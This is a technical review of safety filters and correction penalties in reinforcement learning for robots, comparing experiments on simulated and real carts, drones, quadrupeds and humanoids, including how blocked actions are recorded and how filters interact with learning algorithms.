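The theorem does not apply once someone removes the filter, because a policy that is optimal inside the filter may still propose unsafe actions.

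### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their argument on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated problems. In both, a car with two driven wheels had to stay inside a square wall. The Goal task required it to reach a target without touching any of four pillars, and the Circle task rewarded it for driving fast along a circle. The team trained each method five times with different random seeds and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

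Both filters used a learned value function V and a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter used V to switch between the proposed action and the fallback. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the proposal only if the simulated car safely reached a near standstill. The filtered policies learned with SAC. The two baselines were CPO and an unfiltered SAC learner whose runs ended at each violation.

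The rollout-based filter prevented every violation in all five runs of both tasks. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in V, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle.

Filtering did not lower the final return on either task. On Goal, the two filtered policies performed almost identically, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a significantly higher return than all the others, even when the researchers trained CPO until it stopped improving. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast on Circle often leads into the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts. On Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter has less to prevent.

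These results support the theorem, but the comparison leaves out the earlier training the filters needed. Training the safety policy took two million steps, twenty times the number used for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later training on the task. The researchers also tried several margins for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. CPO had a smaller network than the other methods, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, so its low returns are weak evidence against violation budgets. The rollout-based filter needs an accurate simulation, which is much easier to supply for a simulated car than for a real one.

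### Robots playing against each other

*Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, extends the approach to robots that compete. It proves a similar result for two players with perfect filters. If neither can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The proof does not cover opponents who break the safety rules.

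In the main experiment, two simulated quadrupeds start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained their filter with *MAGICS* (2024), a method in which a safety policy learns against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. In an earlier hardware test of that method, a quadruped withstood a person's tugging for 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons. In the game, the filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses the safety policy if it finds none.

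The comparison included the four unfiltered training methods from the previous section. The researchers tested each resulting policy with and without the filter at deployment, which made eight baselines. They trained every method five times, and each pair of results below comes from 31,200 games.

| Training method | Games won, no filter at deployment | Games won, with filter | Games without a violation, no filter at deployment | Games without a violation, with filter |
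|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the filter | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| Ending runs at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |

Adding the filter after training made the baselines safer, but most of them won only slightly more often. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter cut the win rate of the policy trained by ending runs at a violation from 68.1% to 46.0% and made it no safer. The researchers attribute this to policies that keep proposing actions the filter blocks, because they never learned to work with it. This is strong evidence for training inside the filter if the robot will have one at deployment. However, the policy trained inside the filter still committed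 a violation in one game out of ten, so the result does not show that the filter is reliable.

The filtered policy was also harder to exploit. Its strongest opponent in the tournament won more games than it lost by a margin of 11% of all games, compared with 54% to 75% for the baselines. None of these opponents had trained specifically to beat the filtered policy, so one that did might find more weaknesses.

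In the hardware tests, five policies each played a human ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. The filtered policy reached the line in seven attacks and held it in seven defences. It avoided violations in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender, even though the human reached higher speeds against it than against any other policy.

Overall, the filtered policy was safe in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 14 for the policy trained by ending runs and 8 for the penalised policy. Chance could easily explain the gap between 17 and 14, but probably not the one between 17 and 8. The four other policies ran without a filter on the real robot, so these trials can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of having one at deployment.

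### What an over-cautious filter costs

Critics of filters object that engineers rarely know the safe set, and that the regions they can verify are too small. Yang and colleagues add that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a humanoid never discovers new or efficient ways to move.

Learned filters address part of this objection because, like a penalty, they need only a measure of failure. In their paper on barrier functions, Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on an inverted pendulum that fails when it leans more than 60 degrees. According to the pendulum's equations, a strong enough correction can save it if it passes upright at up to about 3 radians per second. A hand-derived barrier with a valid proof allowed only about 1 radian per second, while the learned filter recovered nearly the entire safe set. All the filters kept the pendulum safe in the tests, so the stricter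 ones restricted its movement more without any measured gain in safety.

The limit of 2d slows the cart, which takes seven steps to move from 0.2 m to within 5 cm of the wall, compared with about four under a permissive filter. Such a limit may keep other robots from finishing the task at all.

Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with a side pocket where it could shelter. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's ordinary controller controlled the robot for 55.3% of steps with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the backup barrier function. With either method, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the ordinary controller controlled the robot for 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal.

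All three filters used the same fallback, but the first two only checked whether the robot could retreat almost immediately. Gatekeeper can also detect when it is safe to continue now and retreat later, because it simulates the controller for up to ten seconds. This simulation is harder during reinforcement learning, when the policy's future actions are partly random.

Filters that rely on cameras face a further difficulty because they usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a safe situation may end up with almost the same numbers as a dangerous one. If the filter can't tell the two apart, it must refuse both or accept both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three such designs in simulation. Two refused so many safe actions that the robot's planner missed most of its goals. The third, which had a separate network to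 extract information about safety, prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. However, more runs ended in contact with a wall with this design than with the other two.

Even an exact filter can keep a robot from completing its task if it is designed only for safety, because standing still at the edge of a gap is safe. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) includes the goal in the filter, which changes the robot's actions so that it can still cross, land and stay safe afterwards. The researchers tested this on a quadruped jumping a 25 cm gap, in simulation and on hardware. With this filter, the robot completed the jump safely far more often than with either of the two filters used for comparison. However, the filter depends on the task, so engineers cannot build it once and use it for every task.

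## The case for blocking and penalising together

When designers combine the two measures, the filter prevents harm while the policy is still bad, and the penalty trains the policy to stop proposing harmful actions. The filter alone doesn't do this, because all the proposals it reduces to the same speed earn the same task reward. If the designer also subtracts reward for the correction, the cart is just as safe, but a proposal of 1.0 m/s scores worse than one of 0.4 m/s.

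### Removing the filter or keeping it

Yang and colleagues remove the filter after training because, on a humanoid, sensor noise makes its estimates unreliable and the robot has little computing power to spare.

Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, used the same method to help a humanoid keep its balance under heavy loads. In simulation, they compared a policy trained with the filter and penalty to one trained without either. With 10 kg on each arm, the first policy had a smaller error in sideways speed (0.142 m/s, against 0.257), and the largest push it survived from every tested direction was 130 newtons, against 110. But with 40 newtons applied to each wrist, its combined error in speed and turning was 13% higher. They tested a single trained policy of each kind, so luck in training could account for some of these differences. After training, the robot runs without the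 filter, and they acknowledge that it therefore has no safety guarantee.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues keep the filter because removing it gives up the guarantee and can also lower performance. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* also keeps it, and tests the trained policy and filter together on new runs. The resulting certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run, but applies only to that pair. In these designs, the penalty serves only to help the policy and filter work together smoothly.

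### Why a robot shakes at the limit

A policy that keeps proposing actions that its filter must correct can cause chattering, in which the motors receive the policy's command at one moment and a very different correction at the next. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) explain that the policy steers the robot towards a boundary until the filter pushes it back. Once the robot has moved away, the policy's next proposal is safe again, so the filter lets it through and the robot returns to the boundary.

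The cart avoids this because its speed limit falls gradually as it approaches the wall. A drone has momentum, and a filter that considers only the current correction may let it get very close to the boundary before making a large correction. In tests on a real drone, the swings near the boundary averaged 16.3 cm from peak to peak. These swings can also make the filter less reliable, because its model of the drone may be inaccurate when commands change so rapidly.

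Changing the filter can reduce the shaking. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig built a filter that minimises corrections over the next ten steps instead of only the current one, which cut the swings to 3.6 cm. A filter can also limit how fast commands change, but it then alters safe commands as well. A correction penalty, unlike either filter, changes the commands the policy itself produces. In the later drone simulations, commands changed about two-thirds less rapidly with a penalty weight of 100 than with a weight of 0.1. A policy trained with a violation penalty and no filter flew almost as smoothly, so a correction penalty is not the only way to make flight smoother.

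### Three forms of correction penalty

A designer can instead subtract a constant from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, rather than penalising the squared correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which penalties proportional to the correction often gave better results than constant penalties or none.

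Yang and colleagues use a barrier-based form with two parts. For the cart, with proposed speed v, executed speed u and distance d from the wall, it is

r = min(2d − v, 0) + exp(−(v − u)²/σ²) − 1

The first part is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the speed limit, counted as a negative reward. The second part depends on the correction and lies between 0 and −1. The constant σ, 0.5 in the navigation task, sets how quickly the second part approaches −1.

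At 0.2 m from the wall, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.6 and 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s, so the corrections are 0.2 and 0.6 m/s.

| Form of penalty | Deduction for 0.6 m/s | Deduction for 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared correction, w = 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Barrier-based, before scaling | 0.35 | 1.36 |

The constant penalty gives a policy that proposes 1.0 m/s no incentive to try 0.6 m/s, because the penalty is the same for both. The squared penalty does provide one, but it is very weak near the limit. For a proposal of 0.41 m/s, it is 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for the barrier-based form. Yang and colleagues multiply their penalty by 100, which would make the penalties for the two proposals in the table 35 and 136. In their navigation task, the reward for the fastest possible progress towards the goal is 20 per step, so the penalty for even a modest correction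 can exceed it.

A squared penalty also depends on the units. If the designer measured the cart's speed in centimetres per second, the penalties for the same two corrections would be 400 and 3,600. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by dividing each correction by half the range of possible actions. For a cart with speeds from 0 to 1 m/s, the corrections become 0.4 and 1.2. With the paper's weight of 0.3, the penalties are about 0.05 and 0.43, whichever units the designer uses for speed.

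A designer can also encourage smaller corrections without changing the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to the policy's training objective that pulls each proposed action towards the filtered one. The term acts on the policy directly, so the critic doesn't have to learn the penalty first.

### Why the penalty need not reduce performance

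*FAITH* leaves out the safety term so that the policy doesn't have to reconcile safety with return. In principle, though, a correction penalty need not cost the robot any task reward. Suppose the filter φ never changes its own output:

φ(s, φ(s, a)) = φ(s, a)

The perfect filter that Oh and colleagues define has this property because its output is always safe and it doesn't change safe actions. The cart's speed limit also has this property, although it is stricter than necessary. It reduces 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s and leaves 0.4 m/s unchanged.

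Take any policy π, and let π′ be the policy that directly proposes what the filter would have executed:

π′(s) = φ(s, π(s))

Both policies execute the same actions, so they earn the same task return J. If P is the expected total of the squared corrections, discounted like the rewards, then P(π′) = 0 and

J(π) − wP(π) ≤ J(π) = J(π′) − wP(π′)

Therefore, for every policy that incurs a penalty, another earns the same task return without one. The best penalised return equals the best unpenalised return, whatever the weight of the penalty, and the best policy under the penalty never triggers a correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same argument in words.

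The proof applies only if the filter is on during training. If the robot carries out its original proposals and the filter only calculates the penalty, an over-strict filter can reduce performance. The cart could safely drive at 0.5 m/s, but would lose reward for doing so.

### When the penalty does have a cost

The argument assumes that the policy can propose exactly what the filter would execute, but random exploration prevents this during training. Suppose the policy aims for the limit of 0.4 m/s, and exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Half of the proposals then exceed the limit, and the average squared correction is 0.005. With w = 100, the average penalty is 0.5 per step, half of the highest reward per step in the drone experiments.

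If the policy aims for 0.3 m/s instead, the penalty falls to about 0.08 per step. The policy will therefore drive more slowly than the filter allows, unless the extra speed is worth more than 0.42 per step. With w = 1, the penalty at the limit would be only 0.005. The barrier-based penalty, with its weight of 100, would be nearly 6 per step because it penalises small corrections more heavily.

Markgraf and colleagues found that a low penalty weight works best when the best safe action lies on the limit. The drone results fit this pattern, since the return with the filter on was highest at a weight of 1 and about 5% lower at 100.

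Softened constraints cause a different problem. A filter may find that no action satisfies all its limits, so engineers often allow it to exceed them at a price. Suppose the cart's filter chooses the executed speed u and an excess ξ to minimise

(v − u)² + λξ, with u ≤ 0.4 + ξ and ξ ≥ 0

If the weight λ is 0.8, the filter turns a proposal of 0.9 m/s into 0.5 m/s and a proposal of 1.0 m/s into 0.6 m/s. The correction is 0.4 m/s in both cases, so the penalty is the same. But the cart can still stop in time at 0.5 m/s and not at 0.6 m/s. If the task rewards speed, training will favour the more dangerous proposal.

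This filter also changes its own output when the policy proposes that output directly. It reduces a proposal of 0.6 m/s to 0.4 m/s, so the proof no longer applies. A higher penalty, λ, for exceeding the filter's limits solves both problems. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, above a certain penalty, the filter exceeds its limits only when no available action stays within them. For a proposal of 1.0 m/s, λ has to be more than 1.2.

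A filter that smooths commands can change a proposed command even when it is safe. Suppose the cart is standing still and its filter executes the average of the previous speed and the permitted one. A safe proposal of 0.4 m/s then becomes 0.2 m/s. The filter halves every safe increase in speed, so a penalty on corrections discourages the policy from speeding up even when doing so is safe.

The policy also needs access to the information the filter uses. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to dodge balls with a head-mounted camera. One version of the reward included a squared-correction penalty calculated from the ball's exact position. With a fixed camera and no filter, a policy trained with this penalty avoided 76% of throws in the more realistic test, compared with 86% for a policy trained without any barrier term.

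When the camera followed the ball, the penalised policy avoided the ball 90% of the time, close to its 92% without a barrier term. Keeping the filter on also raised the fixed-camera result to 90%, but the filter used the ball's exact position. The researchers suggest that the fixed-camera policy couldn't see the ball well enough to learn the rule behind the penalty, and these results support that. With a simpler penalty, based on how fast the ball was approaching the most threatened part of the body, the policy avoided the ball 89% of the time with the fixed camera and no filter.

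### Three mismatches between a policy and its filter

In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effects of penalties and of added information separately. Their method, CoFiT, starts from a tracker, a trained policy that makes a humanoid follow a reference motion supplied by a person, a recording or another program. The reference may pass through obstacles that were absent during the tracker's original training. A barrier-based filter corrects the tracker's commands and stays on after training.

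They describe three mismatches between such a tracker and its filter. The first is in the dynamics. The tracker learned to balance without a filter, so a correction can disturb movements it normally coordinates well. In one simulation, a correction to protect the torso was followed by a sharp forward bend and a raised knee. While the robot was still recovering, its hand reached another constraint.

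The tracker's and filter's objectives also conflict. If the reference puts the robot's hand inside an obstacle, the tracker loses reward as long as the filter keeps the hand out, so it keeps reaching for the reference position and the robot may start to chatter. Training with the filter on doesn't remove this conflict, because the tracker's reward depends on the robot's movement, not on how much the filter corrects.

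The third mismatch is that the filter has information the tracker lacks. If the tracker can't detect a ball near the hand's path, it behaves the same whether the ball is just to the left or just to the right, until the filter intervenes. A penalty can give the tracker an incentive to avoid corrections, but not the information it needs to move in the right direction.

### What CoFiT adds

CoFiT continues training the tracker with the filter on and gives the tracker a description of the nearest constraint. The description includes the robot's clearance, how quickly the clearance is changing, which changes to the action would move the robot away from the constraint, and how much margin remains. The filter already calculates these quantities. The tracker also receives a short history of them and of recent corrections.

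The reward gains three penalties:

r = r_tracker + λ₁r_correction + λ₂r_proposal + λ₃r_excess

The correction term has the same exponential shape as the one in Yang and colleagues' reward, but it measures a correction by its effect on the robot's movement and contact with the ground. The proposal term measures how far the tracker's unfiltered command broke the barrier rule it violated most. The excess term penalises the filter's largest breach of its own limits, which addresses the problem with the softened cart filter. In the main tests with one tracker, TWIST2, the three terms had weights of 1, 0.005 and 0.015.

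Mohnot and colleagues compared 29 designs in simulated scenes with spherical obstacles, training each three times. Giving the tracker only the margin or only the direction of safer actions was no better than giving it no information, but giving it both substantially reduced violations. The full description also worked better than the exact positions of all the obstacles. This suggests that information about how its actions affect a constraint helps the tracker more than the obstacles' locations do.

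Of the penalty terms, the correction term provided most of the benefit and the proposal term added to it. The excess term made little further difference, perhaps because these obstacles were beside the reference path and the filter seldom had to exceed its limits.

### Separating penalties from information

The main simulations used household motions and placed some obstacles directly in the robot's path. Mohnot and colleagues tested two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, training each version three times. The filter was on in every test. The table shows the share of time that any part of the robot violated a constraint and the average distance between points on its body and their reference positions.

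| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| CoFiT (filter, penalties and information) | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

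Compared with training through the filter alone, CoFiT reduced violation time by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC, and the size of the corrections by 59% and 29% respectively.

Most of the improvement for TWIST2 came from the information, which cut violation time by about 14 percentage points whether or not the reward included penalties. Penalties cut violation time by about four points without the information and about three with it. For SONIC, the information cut violation time by about two points, and penalties cut it by about one. Training runs vary enough that the effect of penalties alone on SONIC could be chance.

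Penalties alone made TWIST2's commands smoother, reducing their variation by about 31%, compared with 24% for the information alone. With SONIC, penalties alone barely changed this variation, while the information reduced it by about a fifth.

The penalties also increased tracking error in every comparison. For TWIST2, the increase was 1.7 cm without the information and 0.8 cm with it. This doesn't contradict the proof that a penalty need not worsen performance, because CoFiT's filter uses softened constraints and the trackers explored with random noise. Some of the extra error may come from the robot having to keep its distance from obstacles in its path.

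SONIC's tracking error rose from 7.1 to 12.6 cm when it trained with the filter but without penalties. The researchers suspect this happened because SONIC does not receive the robot's position in the room, but they did not test this. Under CoFiT, SONIC still violated constraints more than a tenth of the time, so better cooperation with a filter does not guarantee safety.

### Ten trials for each tracker and training method

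Mohnot and colleagues then tested the trackers on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to follow a reaching motion that passed too close to a basketball. For each tracker, they ran ten trials with CoFiT and ten with a version that had continued training without the filter. The filter was on in all forty trials.

With TWIST2, CoFiT reduced violation time from 46.9% to 8.1% and tracking error from 9.4 to 7.6 cm. An operator had to stop the robot in five of the ten comparison trials because it was thrashing violently, but in none of the CoFiT trials. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

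The benefit for SONIC was less clear. No trial needed an emergency stop with either version. Violation time fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but this could be due to chance. Tracking error more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

The comparison trackers had never trained with the filter, so the hardware results can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties. The filter also received the positions of the ball and the robot's pelvis from a motion-capture system, which a robot in a home or warehouse wouldn't normally have.

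## What the learning algorithm records when an action is blocked

A filter protects the robot, but it also changes the data the robot learns from. After each step, the algorithm records the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the filter has intervened, the designer has to decide whether to record the action the algorithm proposed or the one the robot carried out, and whether to subtract a penalty from the reward.

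Suppose the cart is 0.2 m from the wall and carries a full cup of water. Its task reward at each step is

r = 1 − 10(u − 0.3)²

where u is the executed speed in metres per second. The best speed is 0.3 m/s, which earns 1. The filter allows up to 0.4 m/s, which earns 0.9. If the policy proposes 0.6 or 1.0 m/s, the filter executes 0.4 m/s in both cases and the cart ends the step 0.16 m from the wall.

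### Four possible records

Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to store a step in which an action is blocked. All four record the state the robot reached as the next state. The table uses a penalty equal to the squared correction.

| What the algorithm stores | After a proposal of 0.6 m/s | After a proposal of 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, actual reward | 0.6 m/s earned 0.9 | 1.0 m/s earned 0.9 |
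| Executed action, actual reward | 0.4 m/s earned 0.9 | 0.4 m/s earned 0.9 |
| Proposed action, reward minus penalty | 0.6 m/s earned 0.86 | 1.0 m/s earned 0.54 |
| Two records | 0.6 m/s earned 0.86, and 0.4 m/s earned 0.9 | 1.0 m/s earned 0.54, and 0.4 m/s earned 0.9 |

Without a penalty, the algorithm has no data showing that 1.0 m/s is a worse proposal than 0.6 m/s. The record "1.0 m/s earned 0.9" is accurate for a cart with a filter, but the same command would send an unfiltered cart into the wall. If the algorithm stores the executed action instead, the record is accurate for 0.4 m/s but omits the proposal.

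### Which algorithms can use each record

An on-policy algorithm needs the proposed action, because its calculations assume that the current policy produced whatever the record contains. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. In the simplest on-policy algorithms, a recorded action a shifts the mean in proportion to

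A(a − 1.0)/0.1²

where A is how much better the step turned out than the critic had estimated. For a typical proposal, one standard deviation from the mean, the factor multiplying A is 10 or −10. These factors average zero over the policy's own proposals, so if every step has the same A, the mean stays roughly where it is.

If the algorithm stores the executed speed of 0.4 m/s instead, the factor is −60 every time. The mean drops sharply towards 0.4 m/s when the steps go better than estimated, and rises when they go worse, so that the policy proposes even higher speeds. Neither change is based on comparing 0.4 m/s with any other speed.

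An off-policy algorithm can store either the proposed action or the executed one, since its critic can learn from actions that some other controller chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest treating the filter as an expert and storing its choice. But a critic trained only on executed actions has no data about 1.0 m/s at this distance from the wall, so the algorithm adjusts the policy using an extrapolated estimate for that speed. If the estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the algorithm keeps storing 0.4 m/s, and nothing corrects the error. Designers can avoid this by passing the policy's proposals through the filter before the critic evaluates them, but the filter then has to run during learning calculations as well as while the robot moves.

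If a filter has a memory, the recorded state must include it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank whose inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. If a controller tries to close the valve one second after opening it, the filter blocks the action. Two seconds later, the filter allows the same action, even if the water level is the same. If the learning algorithm records only the water level, attempts to close the valve will appear to succeed or fail at random.

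Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also give the learner the filter's internal state. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems then converges with the filter in place, provided the filter chooses replacement actions the same way throughout training.

### Punishing a proposal that never ran

Alshiekh and colleagues always give the executed action the reward it earned. They consider either punishing the blocked action or giving it the same reward as the action that replaced it. With the shared reward, the trained policy may well prefer unsafe actions. They accept this because the filter will always replace those actions. They keep the filter on after training in both cases, since punishments don't guarantee that the final policy is safe.

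The options were tested on a simulated robot that had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall or another moving robot. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. In some versions the robot ranked three actions instead of proposing one, and the filter executed the highest-ranked safe action. If the filter rejected all three, the algorithm could update four entries in the table after a single step.

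On the larger grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path. The versions that proposed one action at a time or punished blocked proposals settled on worse paths. The punishment must have interfered with the search, because it can't have changed which path was best. A robot that directly proposes the safe actions along that path is never corrected, so it is never punished.

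This is a single small maze, but it shows that an algorithm can learn well without punishing blocked actions. The table helps because Q-learning compares its entries and takes the highest, so a tie between several unsafe actions does no harm. A neural network that adjusts its proposals gradually has more trouble with ties, as we will see with the cart.

Penalties without a filter did less well in another of their tests, which used a smaller grid with bombs. An unfiltered learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. A filtered learner that ranked three actions and received penalties for corrections did reach it, as did an unfiltered learner without the large penalties.

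### Comparing the records on a simulated drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared all four records on a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten training runs for each. TD3 and DQN are both off-policy algorithms. TD3's policy always gives the same action in a given state, and DQN chooses from a fixed list of actions.

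They also compared two kinds of filter. One executed the safe action closest to the proposed one, as the cart's filter does. The other replaced an unsafe proposal with a random safe action, which for the cart would be a random speed from 0 to 0.4 m/s.

Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both filters. It even beat the average of the unfiltered learners. Storing the proposal without a penalty worked much worse with the closest-action filter than with random replacement. Storing the executed action, alone or alongside the penalised proposal, seemed to help only with the closest-action filter; with random replacement, it lowered performance.

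The results for recording executed actions are averages over all five algorithms, so they don't show how the off-policy algorithms did on their own. Two of the five are versions of PPO, for which recording the executed action is wrong in principle. A random replacement can also be far from anything the policy would have proposed, which makes the error in PPO's update larger. This may be why recording executed actions did worse with random replacement.

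The drone task also favours penalties. The hovering point lies well inside the safe set, so a proposed action that needs correcting is usually a poor one for the task too, and the penalty and the task reward push the policy in the same direction. A task in which the robot's best route runs close to an obstacle would be a harder test of penalties.

### Choosing only among safe actions

A designer can also avoid blocked actions by restricting what the policy may propose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version of their filter that gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step. If the cart could choose from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m/s, its list at 0.2 m would contain only the first three speeds. The proposed and executed actions would then be the same, so the designer would not have to choose which to record.

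A list doesn't work for continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the policy's whole range to fit the safe range. If the safe speeds run from 0 to 0.4 m/s and the policy's output runs from 0 to 1.0, the cart executes

u = 0.4v

An output of 1.0 now gives 0.4 m/s and an output of 0.6 gives 0.24 m/s, so every output gives a different speed. The best output, 0.75, gives the ideal speed of 0.3 m/s.

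Their own method works only if the safe range is centred on the middle of the full range, and meeting this condition can mean excluding some safe actions. The cart's safe range isn't centred this way. On the drone, the method earned less reward on average than random replacement. They also cite a driving study by Brosowsky and colleagues in which restricting the choice of actions led to slightly faster learning than moving each proposed action to the closest safe one.

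### Why equal outcomes can stop learning

Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for what happens when a filter turns several unsafe proposals into the same executed action. The critic's estimate for an action a in state s is meant to equal

q(s, a) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where v(s′) is the expected return from the next state. Proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 m/s lead to the same reward and the same next state, so both have the same value as a proposal of 0.4 m/s. On a graph of value against proposed speed, the curve is flat from 0.4 m/s upwards.

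TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of this curve at the policy's current proposal. The slope is zero at 1.0 m/s, so the policy keeps proposing that speed and the cart keeps earning 0.9 per step, although proposing 0.3 m/s would earn 1. If the best safe speed were 0.4 m/s, the flat curve would not reduce the reward as long as the filter remained in place.

With more than one motor, the filter usually removes only part of the information. Suppose a robot can also move sideways and the filter limits only its forward speed. Proposed forward speeds above the limit all have the same outcome, but different sideways speeds still have different outcomes. If a proposed action breaks two limits at once, the filter may move it to the point where the limits meet, and changing either proposed speed can then have no effect.

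Markgraf and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated drone in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random proposals and then improved a policy with 50 updates. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action, though on a real drone the search might have included unsafe actions. With the filter, the policy's proposals never reached the safe range, and even after filtering, its final proposal was not the best safe action.

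The critic in this example was close to exact. A less accurate critic can help, because a neural network tends to smooth out the sharp bend where the curve becomes flat. Some of the slope on the safe side then extends into the unsafe side and guides the policy back.

### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

In the setups described so far, the filter is part of the environment. The algorithm treats the proposed action as the robot's action and has to learn the filter's effects from data. A designer can instead make the filter the last stage of the policy, so that the policy outputs the action the robot executes. The critic then estimates values only for safe actions.

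Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the policy proposes an action, the filter turns it into a safe one, and the world responds. The proof assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, so that every proposal has exactly one closest safe action.

The learning calculations do differ. With the filter inside the policy, TD3 has to work out how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. By the chain rule, the slope it follows is

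(slope of the critic at the executed action) × (slope of the filter at the proposed action)

At an executed speed of 0.4 m/s, the slope of the cart's immediate reward with respect to speed is −2, so a lower speed would be better. But the filter executes 0.4 m/s for every proposal above 0.4 m/s, so the slope of executed speed with respect to proposed speed is zero there. The product of the two slopes is therefore zero, and the policy again keeps proposing 1.0 m/s.

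Moving the filter therefore doesn't solve the problem. When the filter is in the environment, the slope is missing from the critic, whose errors can partly restore it. If the filter is in the policy instead, the algorithm computes a slope of zero directly from the filter's formula, and errors in the critic can't change that. This is why Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more damage with the filter in the policy.

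For one group of algorithms the choice makes no difference at all. A2C is an on-policy algorithm that draws its proposals at random and trains its critic to estimate the value of states, not actions. It judges a step by quantities of the form

r + γv(s′) − v(s)

which contain no action. It then makes the proposal more or less likely accordingly.

With the filter inside this policy, the executed actions no longer have a smooth distribution. If the cart's proposals have a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% of its steps are at exactly 0.4 m/s. Earlier work by Gros and colleagues shows that the algorithm can avoid this problem by using the probability of the original proposal. The calculation is then the same as with the filter in the environment, so from the same starting point every update is identical. The proof doesn't cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic calculation.

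### Four tasks with and without a remedy

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks. In the first three, the learner had to balance a pendulum upright, keep a drone hovering, and steer a point-like robot to a goal with at least one obstacle always in the way. In the fourth, it controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature steady at low cost.

They trained each version seven times and evaluated it on ten random seeds. With the filter in the environment, the remedy for aliasing was a reward penalty proportional to the squared correction. With the filter in the policy, they tried two remedies, an additional training loss that pulled each proposal towards its filtered version and a second critic that estimated future correction penalties. They tested each remedy with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

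The table gives the average returns for TD3. All are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Where there are two numbers, they come from the best and worst of the four weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 to −45.5 | −10.5 | −8.1 to −8.8 | −7.5 to −9.6 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 to −49.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 to −66.9 | −44.3 to −62.5 |
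| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 to −48.1 | −51.3 | −26.1 to −28.9 | −31.0 to −42.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 to −23.1 | −26.5 | −13.6 to −21.6 | −12.6 to −14.6 |

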